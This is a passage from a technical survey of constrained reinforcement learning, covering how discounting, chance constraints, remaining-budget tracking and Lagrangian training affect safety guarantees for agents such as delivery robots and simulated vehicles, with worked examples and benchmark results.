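For T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and δ = 5%, the permitted rate falls from about one unsafe step in 20,000 to one in 46 million, roughly 2,300 times stricter. The resulting budget for the discounted count is δγᵀ, the same as in Paternain and colleagues' condition for discounted costs. The budget must be this small to cover the worst case, in which all the risk falls on the last step. If the risk is evenly spread, the agent has an accident in about one episode in 46,000, although the designer would have accepted one in 20.

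A designer who wants a guarantee for a whole episode should probably leave the safety cost undiscounted, or choose γ so close to 1 that T(1−γ) is well below 1. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) similarly concludes in a lemma that a discounted limit can replace a limit on the probability of any violation if γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough.

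Mestres and colleagues found that their robots learned better with γ below 1 and a smoother version of the cost. One task was to fly a drone around moving obstacles in ten-second episodes with 100 decisions a second, so an episode of 1,000 steps is realistic. They report that their guarantees are loose, meaning that the robots were safer than guaranteed.

### Limiting the probability directly

A chance constraint limits the probability of any accident, which avoids the slack in the union bound. But the best action can depend on whether the episode has already been unsafe, and the current state may not show this. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), which limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget, therefore lets the policy use information about the episode so far.

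One extra bit in the state is enough to record whether the agent has stayed in a safe set. Schmid and colleagues (2023) add a variable that starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first unsafe step, so its expected final value is the probability of a safe episode. Dynamic programming can then find the policy that maximizes expected task performance plus λ times this probability, and a search over λ finds the value that gives the required level of safety. An optimal policy needs to combine at most two deterministic policies, with the agent choosing one at random before it starts. The method avoids the union bound, which Schmid and colleagues describe as especially conservative over long horizons, but it requires a model of the environment.

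Without a model, the agent has to learn from trial runs. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy so that actions followed by good results become more likely. In Chen and colleagues' basic formula for the chance constraint, every action in an episode gets a score of 1 if the episode was safe and 0 if it was not, so unsafe episodes contribute nothing to learning about safety. With a 1% risk at each of 1,000 steps, an untrained agent completes a safe episode about once in 23,000 attempts.

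Their improved formula scores each action by the estimated chance of staying safe from the next step to the end of the episode, so the agent can also learn from the safe part of an episode that later goes wrong. This version reached 95.3% on the lunar lander, but it needs a good estimate of that chance. In the navigation task, Chen and colleagues fitted an estimate based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, and other tasks may not have such a convenient measure. Mestres and colleagues found that a direct chance constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse, and used cumulative costs in their robot experiments.

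Checking that the probability of an accident is small also takes many episodes. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, count safe and unsafe episodes and calculate how confident one can be that the true rate of safe episodes meets the target. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, 58 safe episodes in a row give 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. Reaching the same confidence for a rate of at least 99.9% takes 2,994 safe episodes in a row. Paternain and colleagues evaluated their policies on 500 episodes at a time. Even if all 500 were safe, the confidence in a rate of at least 99.9% would be only 39%.

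A more basic drawback of chance constraints is that they treat an episode with one unsafe step the same as an episode with a thousand, so further violations carry no penalty after the first. Once the delivery robot has crashed, it can drive fast for the rest of the round, which is the main reason it earns 15.35 instead of 15 under a direct limit. An expected count, by contrast, increases with every further unsafe step.

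An agent may even fail on purpose, using its permitted failures to save effort. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area. It had to succeed at least 60% of the time, with as little effort as possible. In the simplest of four environments, the standard solution used an average effort of 16.38 in successful runs and 0.96 in failed ones. In most of the failed runs, the robot stayed near the start.

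The proposed remedy is to leave the effort of failed runs out of the objective. In an environment with a narrow gap through the unsafe area, this cut the average effort of successful runs from 16.23 to 14.31, because the robot now tried the risky shortcut. Under the standard solution, most failures occurred because the robot never set off, while under the new one they came from risky manoeuvres near the unsafe area. An airline that wants to save fuel on the flights that arrive can sensibly leave out the fuel used by crashed aircraft. But if a robot can fail harmlessly by staying where it is, the remedy may replace those failures with collisions.

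## What happens to the limit once part of the budget is spent?

A designer sets a budget before a run begins, but the agent makes most of its decisions later, when some of the budget may be gone. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 4 for a ten-step round, without discounting, and makes a new plan before every step. If each new plan starts from a fresh budget of 4, each can begin with a fast step and schedule the slow steps for later. The robot then drives fast for all ten steps, at a total cost of 10, even though every plan met the limit.

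So the limit has to change during the run. An ordinary Markov decision process without constraints has no such problem. By Bellman's principle of optimality, a policy that is best from the first state is also best from every state it can reach. This property is called time consistency: a plan judged best at the start is still judged best when the agent reconsiders it later. Limits on expected cost lack it, even if the agent keeps its accounts correctly. (Other ways of measuring risk can lack it too. Discounting can make an agent with an entropic risk measure, which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight, reverse its preferences, and nested risk measures avoid reversals by reassessing risk at every step.)

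### Haviv's example

The standard illustration comes from a 1996 paper by Moshe Haviv, which Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse in detail. An agent starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it moves into region 1, where it stays for ever, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it arrives at state y, the only place where it has a choice:

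- action a leads to region 2, which pays $10 per step;
- action b leads to region 3, which pays $20 per step and where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states.

The limit applies to the long-run average. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

The best action at y depends on where the agent started. For an agent that starts at y, b is best, because 0.10 is below the limit and the reward is double. For an agent that starts at x, planning to choose b at y gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so it has to choose a.

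To find the limit that applies on arrival at y, call it L and require the overall average to be 0.125:

> 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × L = 0.125, which gives L = 0.05

Chong and colleagues say that the agent "spent" 0.075 of the constraint in going from x to y. The word is a little misleading, because a single move has no effect on a long-run average and so the agent did no harm on the way. The missing 0.075 accounts for the harm in region 1, which this agent did not enter and can no longer reach. They quote a definition of time consistency by Shapiro that rules this out, since it requires that decisions not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen.

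Limits on the total cost of an episode work the same way. If half of the delivery robot's rounds begin with an unavoidable cost of 6, an average budget of 4 per round leaves an average of 2 for the other rounds, even though they have incurred no cost yet.

By contrast, the weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, stays the same throughout. Chong and colleagues prove that if the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, using the λ that is right at x, the same equation describes its best action at every state it reaches. The agent therefore has no reason to change its plan along the way.

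### Squander or save

In Haviv's example the limit becomes stricter on the way. Chong and colleagues add an example in which it becomes absurdly loose. A person wins the lottery with a small probability ε. A winner can squander the money or save it, and a loser can buy a yacht or not. The limit is that the person should be broke for at most 30% of the time, on average. A loser who buys the yacht is broke 40% of the time, and one who doesn't is broke 20% of the time. So losers must not buy it, and this leaves some of the limit unused. The limit for winners follows as before:

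> (1−ε) × 0.2 + ε × L = 0.3, which gives L = 0.2 + 0.1/ε

If ε is 50%, a winner is allowed to be broke 40% of the time. If ε is 1%, the formula gives 1,020%, so there is effectively no limit. Chong and colleagues conclude that for ε below 1/11 the best plan for a winner is to squander everything, but the formula already reaches 100% at ε = 1/8. This happens because winning is so unlikely that whatever a winner does hardly changes the average. The winner's wealth plays no part.

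The main safety concern is a rare emergency. Suppose an agent may average up to 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, ordinary episodes average 24, and one episode in a thousand contains an emergency. The budget then allows 1,024 unsafe steps in an emergency episode, more than the episode contains. If emergencies are rare enough, the budget doesn't limit unsafe behavior in the situation the designer probably cared about most.

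### A defect or correct accounting?

Haviv attributed the problem to the form of the constraint, and Chong and colleagues largely agree. They hold that a constraint should apply only to things the agent controls. At y the agent cannot influence what happens in region 1, so harm there should not restrict its choice.

There is also a good case for the original arithmetic. If an operator has 1,000 robots that all start at x, and a regulator caps bad time at 12.5% across the fleet, about 500 robots end up in region 1 with 20% bad time. The others must then stay at 5% to make up for this, because the fleet's average would be 15% if they chose b. This argument works if the budget is meant to limit total harm over many runs, but it is much weaker if the budget is a promise to the people near one particular robot, who gain nothing when the other 999 behave well. The lottery example is harder to defend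 on either reading, since few regulators would want a fleet to save up its permitted harm for emergencies.

Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to every run instead of the average, so a lottery winner can't squander the money. In a variant where winners can afford the yacht and losers can't, the rule lets only winners buy it, which seems right. But in Haviv's original example no policy meets this limit, because half of all runs end in region 1 whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore limit only regions 2 and 3. The agent then chooses b at y wherever it started, and the plan is time consistent. But nothing then limits the harm in region 1, and the overall average rises to 0.15.

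*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead derives a "risk-to-go" from the conditions for an optimal policy, uses it to obtain a time-consistent plan, and tests the method on Haviv's counterexample.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

If the right action depends on how much budget is left, the agent needs to know that amount. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that has only two actions. Going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a damage budget of d, the best plan is to go left d times and then right. A policy that looks only at the current position can't take into account how many times the agent has already gone left. The only such policy that never exceeds the budget always goes right, so it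 earns none of the reward for going left.

The remedy is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. Wachi and colleagues define it for discounted costs as

> bₜ = ( d − c₀ − γ_c c₁ − … − γ_cᵗ⁻¹ cₜ₋₁ ) / γ_cᵗ

The bracket contains what is left of the original budget. Dividing by γ_cᵗ restates it in the units of the current step, in which a cost incurred now counts in full. One step later, the bracket has shrunk by γ_cᵗcₜ and the divisor is γ_cᵗ⁺¹, so

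> bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ) / γ_c, with b₀ = d

The new budget depends only on the old budget and the latest cost, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything else about the past. Since costs are never negative, a run's total cost stays within d exactly when cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step.

When γ_c = 1, the update only subtracts the cost incurred, but when γ_c is below 1, unspent budget also grows. At γ_c = 0.99, the remaining budget is 152 times as large after 500 steps without cost. This growth is why the delivery robot's plan to drive slowly for nine steps and fast from then on fits a discounted budget of 4. With γ_c = 0.9, the budget grows to 10.3 over the nine slow steps, and driving fast forever after that has a discounted cost of 10.

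When the limit applies to the average, this growth is another case of the lottery effect. If discounting represents a 1% chance that the run stops after each step, only one run in 152 is still going at step 500. Because so few runs get that far, the budget allows 152 times as much harm at that step as at the start.

### Limits that hold in every run

Once the remaining budget is in the state, an algorithm can drop the constraint and solve an ordinary decision problem, at least if the limit applies to every run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), do this by changing the reward. The agent receives its normal reward while the remaining budget is zero or more, and a reward of minus infinity once the budget is negative. Any policy with a finite score therefore stays within budget with probability 1.

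A learning algorithm can't handle an infinite penalty, so training uses a large finite one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy for any finite penalty needs only the state and the remaining budget as inputs. As the penalty grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem. For a given finite penalty, however, the agent may still exceed the budget if the reward for doing so is high enough. Wachi and colleagues classify the method as safe after training has converged, with no guarantee during training.

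The method works with most existing algorithms because it changes only the environment. The budget is the starting value of one state variable, so if training episodes start with different budgets, a single policy can learn to stay within all of them. But the method uses the discounted update above, so its guarantee for every run applies to the discounted total cost, and unspent budget grows here too.

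Yu and colleagues use a milder penalty for limits on the long-run average. Their extra state variable records the cumulative violation, which is the amount by which the total cost so far exceeds what the limit allows. The penalty is zero while the total is within the limit, then rises slowly at first and eventually linearly, so that no single step has an enormous effect. The total violation during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times as long has about ten times the total violation and a tenth of the violation per step. This guarantee is weaker than Sauté RL's, but it covers the learning period.

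### Anytime constraints

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) requires the cost so far to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. If costs can't be negative, this is the same as limiting the final total in every run. The two limits differ when something can refill the budget. For example, a car can't drive to a petrol station on an empty tank, even if refuelling there would bring its final total back within the budget.

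A two-step example shows how far a run can exceed a limit on expected cost. In the first step, whatever the agent does, it incurs a cost of d/(2δ) with probability δ and no cost otherwise, so the expected cost is d/2. In the second step, the agent can collect a large reward at a cost of d. With a budget of d on expected cost, a policy can take the reward half of the time, whether or not the first cost occurred, for a total expected cost of d/2 + d/2 = d. With probability δ/2, both costs occur, and the run costs d/(2δ) + d. For δ = 1%, one run in 200 costs 51 times the budget. This factor grows without bound as δ approaches zero.

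When δ is small, the overspending comes from a first cost that exceeds the budget by itself and that no policy could have avoided, so the example is weaker evidence against a limit on expected cost than it seems. A fair comparison uses δ = 50%, where the first cost is either d or zero. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward only when that cost was zero, and it never overspends. The policy with a limit on expected cost spends 2d in a quarter of all runs and gets no more reward on average. Such a limit can also allow large overspending that the agent could have avoided. Suppose one fast step in a hundred ends in a crash with a cost of 100. An expected budget of 4 then allows the delivery robot four fast steps, and in about 4% of rounds these cost at least 25 times the budget.

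McMahan and Zhu solve the problem by adding the cost so far to the state and removing every action that could take the total over the budget, however unlikely that outcome is. They prove that the best policy then needs no randomness, unlike under a limit on expected cost. Castellano and colleagues arrive at a similar rule by computing the smallest budget with which each action is safe:

> minimal budget of an action = the maximum, over all possible next states, of (damage on the way + smallest minimal budget of any action there)

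An agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least this number. The calculation starts from zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. It depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. The rule is therefore strict, because a one-in-a-billion chance of damage counts the same as a certainty. In many real environments almost anything is possible, so the rule may exclude every action.

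Exact solutions can also take a long time to compute. With many different costs, the number of possible totals can double at every step. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem includes the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. This makes it NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard. Rounding the costs makes the computation much faster. In their experiments, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while a rounded version that may overspend by up to 10% took two seconds for 100 steps. A designer who can't accept any overspending can give the rounded version a budget of d/1.1 and accept a lower reward.

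### Turning the remaining budget into a threshold

A policy trained without a budget can still stay within one if a separate filter checks its actions. Tomashevskiy builds such a filter for simulated driving. Before each step, the filter sets a cost threshold by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025. If the agent has spent 20 by the halfway point, the threshold falls to 0.01. Dense or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. When the policy proposes an action with a cost above the threshold, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

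The paper's theorem on the total cost assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. They add up to more if the agent uses less than it is allowed, because the unused part raises all later thresholds. The total cost still stays within the budget, since no step can use more than its share of what remains. A more serious assumption is that every state has a sufficiently safe alternative, which a car boxed in by traffic may not have. The filter also requires an action's cost to be known in advance.

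How the designer measures cost also matters. Tomashevskiy uses distance to other vehicles, so a step can be slightly or very unsafe. If cost were 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, a threshold of 0.025 would forbid every unsafe step. An agent that had spent nothing could act unsafely only in about the last 25 steps of the episode.

In four driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, the filter cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The benefit was small in the merging task at the highest level of change, where the rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198. The only comparison is with the same policy without a filter, so the results show that filtering prevents collisions, but not whether a threshold based on the remaining budget does better than a fixed one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026)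 describes a related system that also predicts how conditions will change. Its guarantee likewise depends on a valid division of the budget and on the existence of safe actions.

### Charging for risk instead of harm

Subtracting actual costs works when the limit applies to every run. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) point out in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that it can fail when the limit applies to expected cost. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of crashing at each fast step, a crash costs 100, and the budget for ten steps is 4. A fast step has an expected cost of 1, which fits the budget. If the robot doesn't crash, nothing is subtracted, so the budget is still 4 and another fast step fits too. The robot therefore keeps driving fast unless it crashes. The chance of a crash within ten steps is 9.6%, so the expected cost is 9.6, more than twice the budget.

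Their alternative, called soft budget-tracking, charges the agent for the risk it takes:

> new budget = V(new state) + (old budget − Q(old state, action)) / γ_c

Here V is the lowest expected future cost that the agent can achieve from a state, and Q is the lowest it can achieve if it first takes a given action. For the robot, V is 0 on an open road and Q for a fast step is 1. After a fast step without a crash, the budget is 0 + 4 − 1 = 3. After a crash, the robot faces an unavoidable cost of 100, so its budget becomes 100 + 4 − 1 = 103, which falls to 3 once it incurs that cost. Either way, the robot can take four fast steps in total. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent that chooses only actions whose Q is no greater than its current budget always has such an action available and meets the original limit on expected cost.

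The rule also deals with the lottery by allowing every branch its own unavoidable cost plus the same amount of slack, which prevents a policy where all the slack goes to an unlikely branch. With a small ε, a lottery winner could be broke about 10 percentage points more of the time than under the safest choice. The rule is therefore stricter than the original limit. But it still limits an average, so a crash doesn't make the robot more careful afterwards.

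Brahmanage and Kumar apply the method to learning from recorded data, for example for ships in the crowded Singapore Strait, where an agent cannot learn by trial and error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method that also accepts a new budget at any time without retraining. It generates whole candidate runs and steers the generation towards those that earn a high reward within the budget. The method is meant to keep every run within the budget, but its derivation is exact only when actions have predictable results.

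Brahmanage and Kumar compared soft budget-tracking with four other methods that can adapt to different budgets, using 38 benchmark tasks in three groups. Soft budget-tracking's average costs in the three groups were 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. CAPS was the only other method whose average cost stayed below the limit in all three. The two methods earned almost the same reward in the first two groups, but in the third, a set of driving tasks, soft budget-tracking scored 0.69 and CAPS 0.38. Individual results varied widely. On one robot task, the average cost was 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210 percentage points, so some results must have been far over the limit.

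## How is a cumulative cost limit enforced in training?

If the environment is small and its model is known, a linear program gives the best policy exactly, without training. Larger problems need approximate methods, most of which adjust the Lagrange multiplier λ (the weight on cost) during training.

### The exact solution

The unknowns in the linear program are visit frequencies instead of action probabilities. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

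> x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward and cost are then simple weighted sums of these numbers. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, note that this turns the whole problem into a linear program:

> maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)
>
> subject to: Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d
>
> and, for every state s′: Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

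Each x(s, a) must be nonnegative, and μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The last line requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Under the solution, the agent takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

The delivery robot has one state, so the only unknowns are x_fast and x_slow. With γ = 0.9, the balance equation is x_fast + x_slow = 1 + 0.9(x_fast + x_slow), so they add up to 10. The robot maximises 2x_fast + x_slow with x_fast at most 4. The solution is 4 fast steps and 6 slow ones, so the robot drives fast with probability 0.4 and earns a reward of 14. One more unit of budget would turn one slow step into a fast one and add 1 to the reward, so the multiplier λ is 1.

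The linear program also shows why the best policy may need randomness. If the program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints (not counting the requirement that no x be negative). With n states, there are n balance equations and one budget constraint, so at most n + 1 unknowns are positive. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one positive unknown, so the agent mixes two actions in at most one state.

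The starting probabilities μ appear in the constraints, so the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, as in Haviv's example.

The method needs one unknown for every pair of state and action. A robot arm with ten joint angles, each rounded to one of 100 values, has 10²⁰ states.

### Searching for the multiplier

Learning methods usually work with the Lagrangian, which is the expected reward minus λ times the excess cost:

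> L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

J_r and J_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost. For any λ of zero or more, the highest possible value of L is at least the reward of the best policy within the budget. For the robot, this highest value is 17 at λ = 0.5, 14 at λ = 1 and 18 at λ = 2. The minimum over λ is 14, the same as the answer from the linear program. Ding and colleagues use the general result that this minimum equals the best reward within the budget whenever some policy has an expected total cost strictly below the limit.

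Training therefore alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the combined reward r − λc, and then it adjusts the multiplier:

> λ ← max( 0, λ + η (J_c − d) )

The learning rate η sets the size of the adjustment to λ. λ rises if the policy's cumulative cost exceeds the limit, which gives cost more weight in the next round, and falls if the cost stays under the limit.

Training can fail to settle on one policy, as the robot example shows. Suppose η = 0.1, λ starts at 0.1, and the robot switches to the best policy for the current λ before every adjustment. It always drives fast when λ is below 1, which costs 10 and raises λ by 0.6, and always drives slowly when λ is above 1, which costs nothing and lowers λ by 0.4. After the first adjustment, λ cycles through 0.7, 1.3, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.1 forever. The robot drives fast in two of every five rounds, so its average cost over each cycle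 is exactly 4, but each policy it uses costs either 10 or 0.

Ding and colleagues object that many earlier guarantees cover only an average over training, which can hide such swings. Stopping at λ = 1 would not help, because all policies then tie. One of their remedies is a small bonus for randomness. With a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of the robot's choice (a measure of how random it is), the probability of driving fast falls smoothly as λ rises, passing 0.4 near λ = 1.04. They prove that with such a bonus the current policy approaches the best one, up to a small error that depends on the size of the bonus. A designer can offset this error by tightening the limit slightly.

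Neural network policies change only a little between adjustments, so they don't jump like this, but the multiplier still lags behind. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a Lagrangian method, it roughly met its limit until about the 350th iteration. Then it learned to run, and its cost spiked before the multiplier caught up. In simpler tasks, they tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the reward substantially. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used OmniSafe software library, also warns that a high starting value or learning rate may lead to low reward, while low values may lead to violations.

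### Cost critics

The multiplier says how much cost matters, but the agent also has to work out which actions caused it. Most methods train a cost critic for this, a neural network that predicts the discounted future cost from each state. After each step, training moves the prediction for the old state towards

> cost of this step + γ_c × prediction for the new state

From these predictions, the algorithm estimates each action's cost advantage, A_c, which is how much more future cost the action leads to than the policy's average choice in that state. A second critic does the same for reward. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, combines the two as

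> (A_r − λ A_c) / (1 + λ)

and makes actions with a high score more likely. The division keeps the score from growing with λ. It also means that reward has a weight of only 1/(1 + λ), which is one half at λ = 1 and about 3% at λ = 35.

### How far can one update overshoot?

Constrained policy optimization, the method of Achiam and colleagues, doesn't wait for a multiplier to adjust. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet two conditions: the estimated cost is within the limit, and the policy is close to the old one. It computes a new multiplier from scratch each time. The estimate of the new policy's cost is

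> cost of the old policy + (average cost advantage of the new actions) / (1−γ)

This estimate isn't exact, because the average is over the states that the old policy visited, and the new policy will visit somewhat different ones. Achiam and colleagues bound the damage:

> cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2D) γ m / (1−γ)²

D is the maximum allowed change in the policy, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The number m is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from adding up cost over the effective horizon, and the other appears because a change in actions also changes the states the agent visits afterwards.

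The bound follows from the paper's earlier results, but it is not very informative at common discount factors. Raising the robot's probability of driving fast from 1/3 to 0.4 uses nearly all of a D of 0.01, and m is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.067.

| γ | Bound on the overshoot, D = 0.01 | The same for the robot's update | Highest possible total, if a step costs at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
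| 0.9 | 12.7 × m | 0.85 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 × m | 93 | 100 |
| 0.995 | 5,629 × m | 375 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 141,280 × m | 9,419 | 1,000 |

The robot has only one state, so the estimate is exact and the true overshoot is zero in every row. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.4 per step corresponds to a total of 40. The bound allows a total of 133, even though no policy can exceed 100. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995 and D = 0.01. With those values, the bound exceeds 5,600 if the new policy adds one unit of expected cost in just one state.

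So the method has to be judged by experiments. Its practical safeguards include a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward when no nearby policy appears to meet the limit. In most tasks, it also adds to the cost a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps. Achiam and colleagues found that the method kept cost close to the limit, and that the added term almost completely compensated for the remaining errors. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, tested constrained policy optimization on six simulated robots with speed limits. Its average final cost was below the limit in all six, while a Lagrangian method exceeded the limit by almost 9% in one. Zhang and colleagues' own method, FOCOPS, earned more reward than constrained policy optimization in all six, but its cost was slightly above the limit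 in two.

### Which total does the limit apply to?

Critics are trained on discounted costs, but benchmarks usually evaluate agents on their undiscounted total cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the usual limit is a total cost of 25 over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Whether a trained agent meets this limit depends largely on whether the Lagrange multiplier is updated using the discounted or undiscounted total, which varies between implementations.

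SafePO updates the multiplier using the total cost of recent episodes and a limit of 25, while its training uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* compares the mean episode cost with the limit, and the library sets the critic's γ_c separately. Both libraries therefore update the multiplier using the same total that the benchmark scores.

The pseudocode for FOCOPS instead uses the discounted sum, and the published results are consistent with this. In the HalfCheetah task, the cost of each step is the robot's speed, and the reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The trained robot's total reward was about 1,612 over 1,000 steps, so its speeds must add up to at least that much, but the reported cost is 152. A discounted sum at γ = 0.99 would be about a tenth of the undiscounted sum. The limits in these experiments are also discounted, so comparing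 the costs with them is fair. But anyone who uses this pseudocode with the benchmark's limit of 25 has to convert that limit to the discounted scale first.

Tracking the undiscounted total doesn't remove the mismatch, because the critic still discounts future costs. The effect is milder than in the earlier examples, where a robot could save all its fast driving for later. The FOCOPS pseudocode, for instance, gives every recorded step the same weight when it updates the policy, so an unsafe action at step 900 counts as much as one at step 10. Harm counts for less only if it comes long after the action that caused it. At γ_c = 0.99, a cost 300 steps after the action has a weight of 5%.

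This can waste a budget even when the total cost meets the limit. Suppose an episode offers 50 risky shortcuts, each with a reward of 2 and an immediate cost of 1. It also offers 50 chances to skip maintenance, each with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 that arrives 300 steps later. With a limit of 25, the best plan takes 25 shortcuts and earns 50. But the agent stops taking shortcuts once λ exceeds 2 and keeps skipping maintenance until λ reaches about 20. So λ settles near 20, where the agent takes no shortcuts and skips maintenance 25 times. This meets the limit exactly but earns only 25.

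The obvious remedy, training the critic with γ_c = 1, makes learning harder. *SaFormer* (2023), a paper on learning from recorded data, found that two methods based on learned cost predictions became extremely unstable at γ_c = 1 and broke the limit. Its own method, which gives a sequence model the cost limit as an input, still worked. Achiam and colleagues instead had to shorten the horizon because, in their more complex tasks, long-range estimates of the cost advantage exaggerated the effect of policy changes and led to unsafe steps. They settled on a setting that halves the weight of observed costs with each further step and uses the critic's estimates for the rest.

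Evaluating agents differently from how they were trained can introduce another mismatch. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* evaluated trained agents on the navigation task PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 25. Four methods, three of them Lagrangian, had mean costs of 47 to 55. The evaluation removed the policies' randomness, so each agent always took its average action. For the delivery robot, always taking the likelier action would lower the cost from 4 to 0, but with a budget of 6 it would raise the cost from 6 to 10. Removing the randomness may therefore explain part of the excess cost in the evaluation, although differences in training could too.

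### Less overshoot near the limit

*CSPO* addresses the lag of the multiplier. While the cost is above the limit, it adds a correction to λ:

> effective multiplier = λ + k × (excess cost) / (slope)²

The slope measures how strongly the estimated cost reacts to small changes in the policy, and k is a number between 0 and 1. The correction is weak where the slope is steep, because a small change is enough to get back under the limit and a large correction would overshoot. The correction is zero at the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best. For the delivery robot at λ = 1, any policy with a cost above 4 now has a penalty above 1 and moves back towards 4, whereas the ordinary method leaves all policies tied.

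On nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, CSPO's average cost late in training ranged from 4.8 to 24.5. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, exceeded the limit in four tasks, by up to 5.5. In all four navigation tasks, CSPO earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. With the running robot HalfCheetah, it earned less than FOCOPS (2,008 compared with 2,871), and both stayed within the limit.

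The policy still breaks the limit at times during training. In three running tasks, it took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 training rounds to get back under the limit where the slope was gentle, and 5.3 to 7.5 where it was steep. The method used a k of 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so it replaces some of the usual tuning with tuning k.

### A limit of zero

If no unsafe step is acceptable, the natural limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an expected total of zero means no cost at any step. This is true of both discounted and undiscounted totals, so it doesn't matter which one is limited.

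A cost limit of zero makes training harder. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier λ can then rise but not fall, because the cost is never below the limit. SafePO's default learning rate for λ is 0.035, and its optimiser raises λ by roughly that much at each update if the cost stays positive. After 1,000 updates λ could be about 35, which would give reward a weight of only 3%.

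Constrained policy optimization has a different problem, which Wagner and colleagues illustrate with two states. The agent can enter the second state or stay out. In the second state, one action earns a reward and the other has a cost. An untrained agent sometimes picks the costly action, so the method goes into recovery and reduces cost as fast as it can. Staying out also reduces cost, so no update makes the agent more likely to enter. If the agent enters half the time at first, it can never earn more than half the possible reward, even though entering and picking the rewarded action is safe.

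SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, if the number of states is finite, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward compatible with it. They compared the practical version with ten other methods, all with a cost limit of zero. The table shows results for two of the seven tasks.

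| Method | Car Circle: safe episodes | Car Circle: reward | Point Goal: safe episodes | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 13 | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 8.7 | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.4 | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |

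In Car Circle, SB-TRPO matches the safety of constrained policy optimization and earns almost eight times the reward. Point Goal is much harder. About a third of SB-TRPO's episodes there contain a violation, despite the cost limit of zero, and the safest methods earn negative rewards. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare costs and noisy estimates affect all the methods, and they recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use.

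A looser limit didn't solve this. When Wagner and colleagues gave the other methods a limit of 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

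## Does a limit on average cost protect against the worst episodes?

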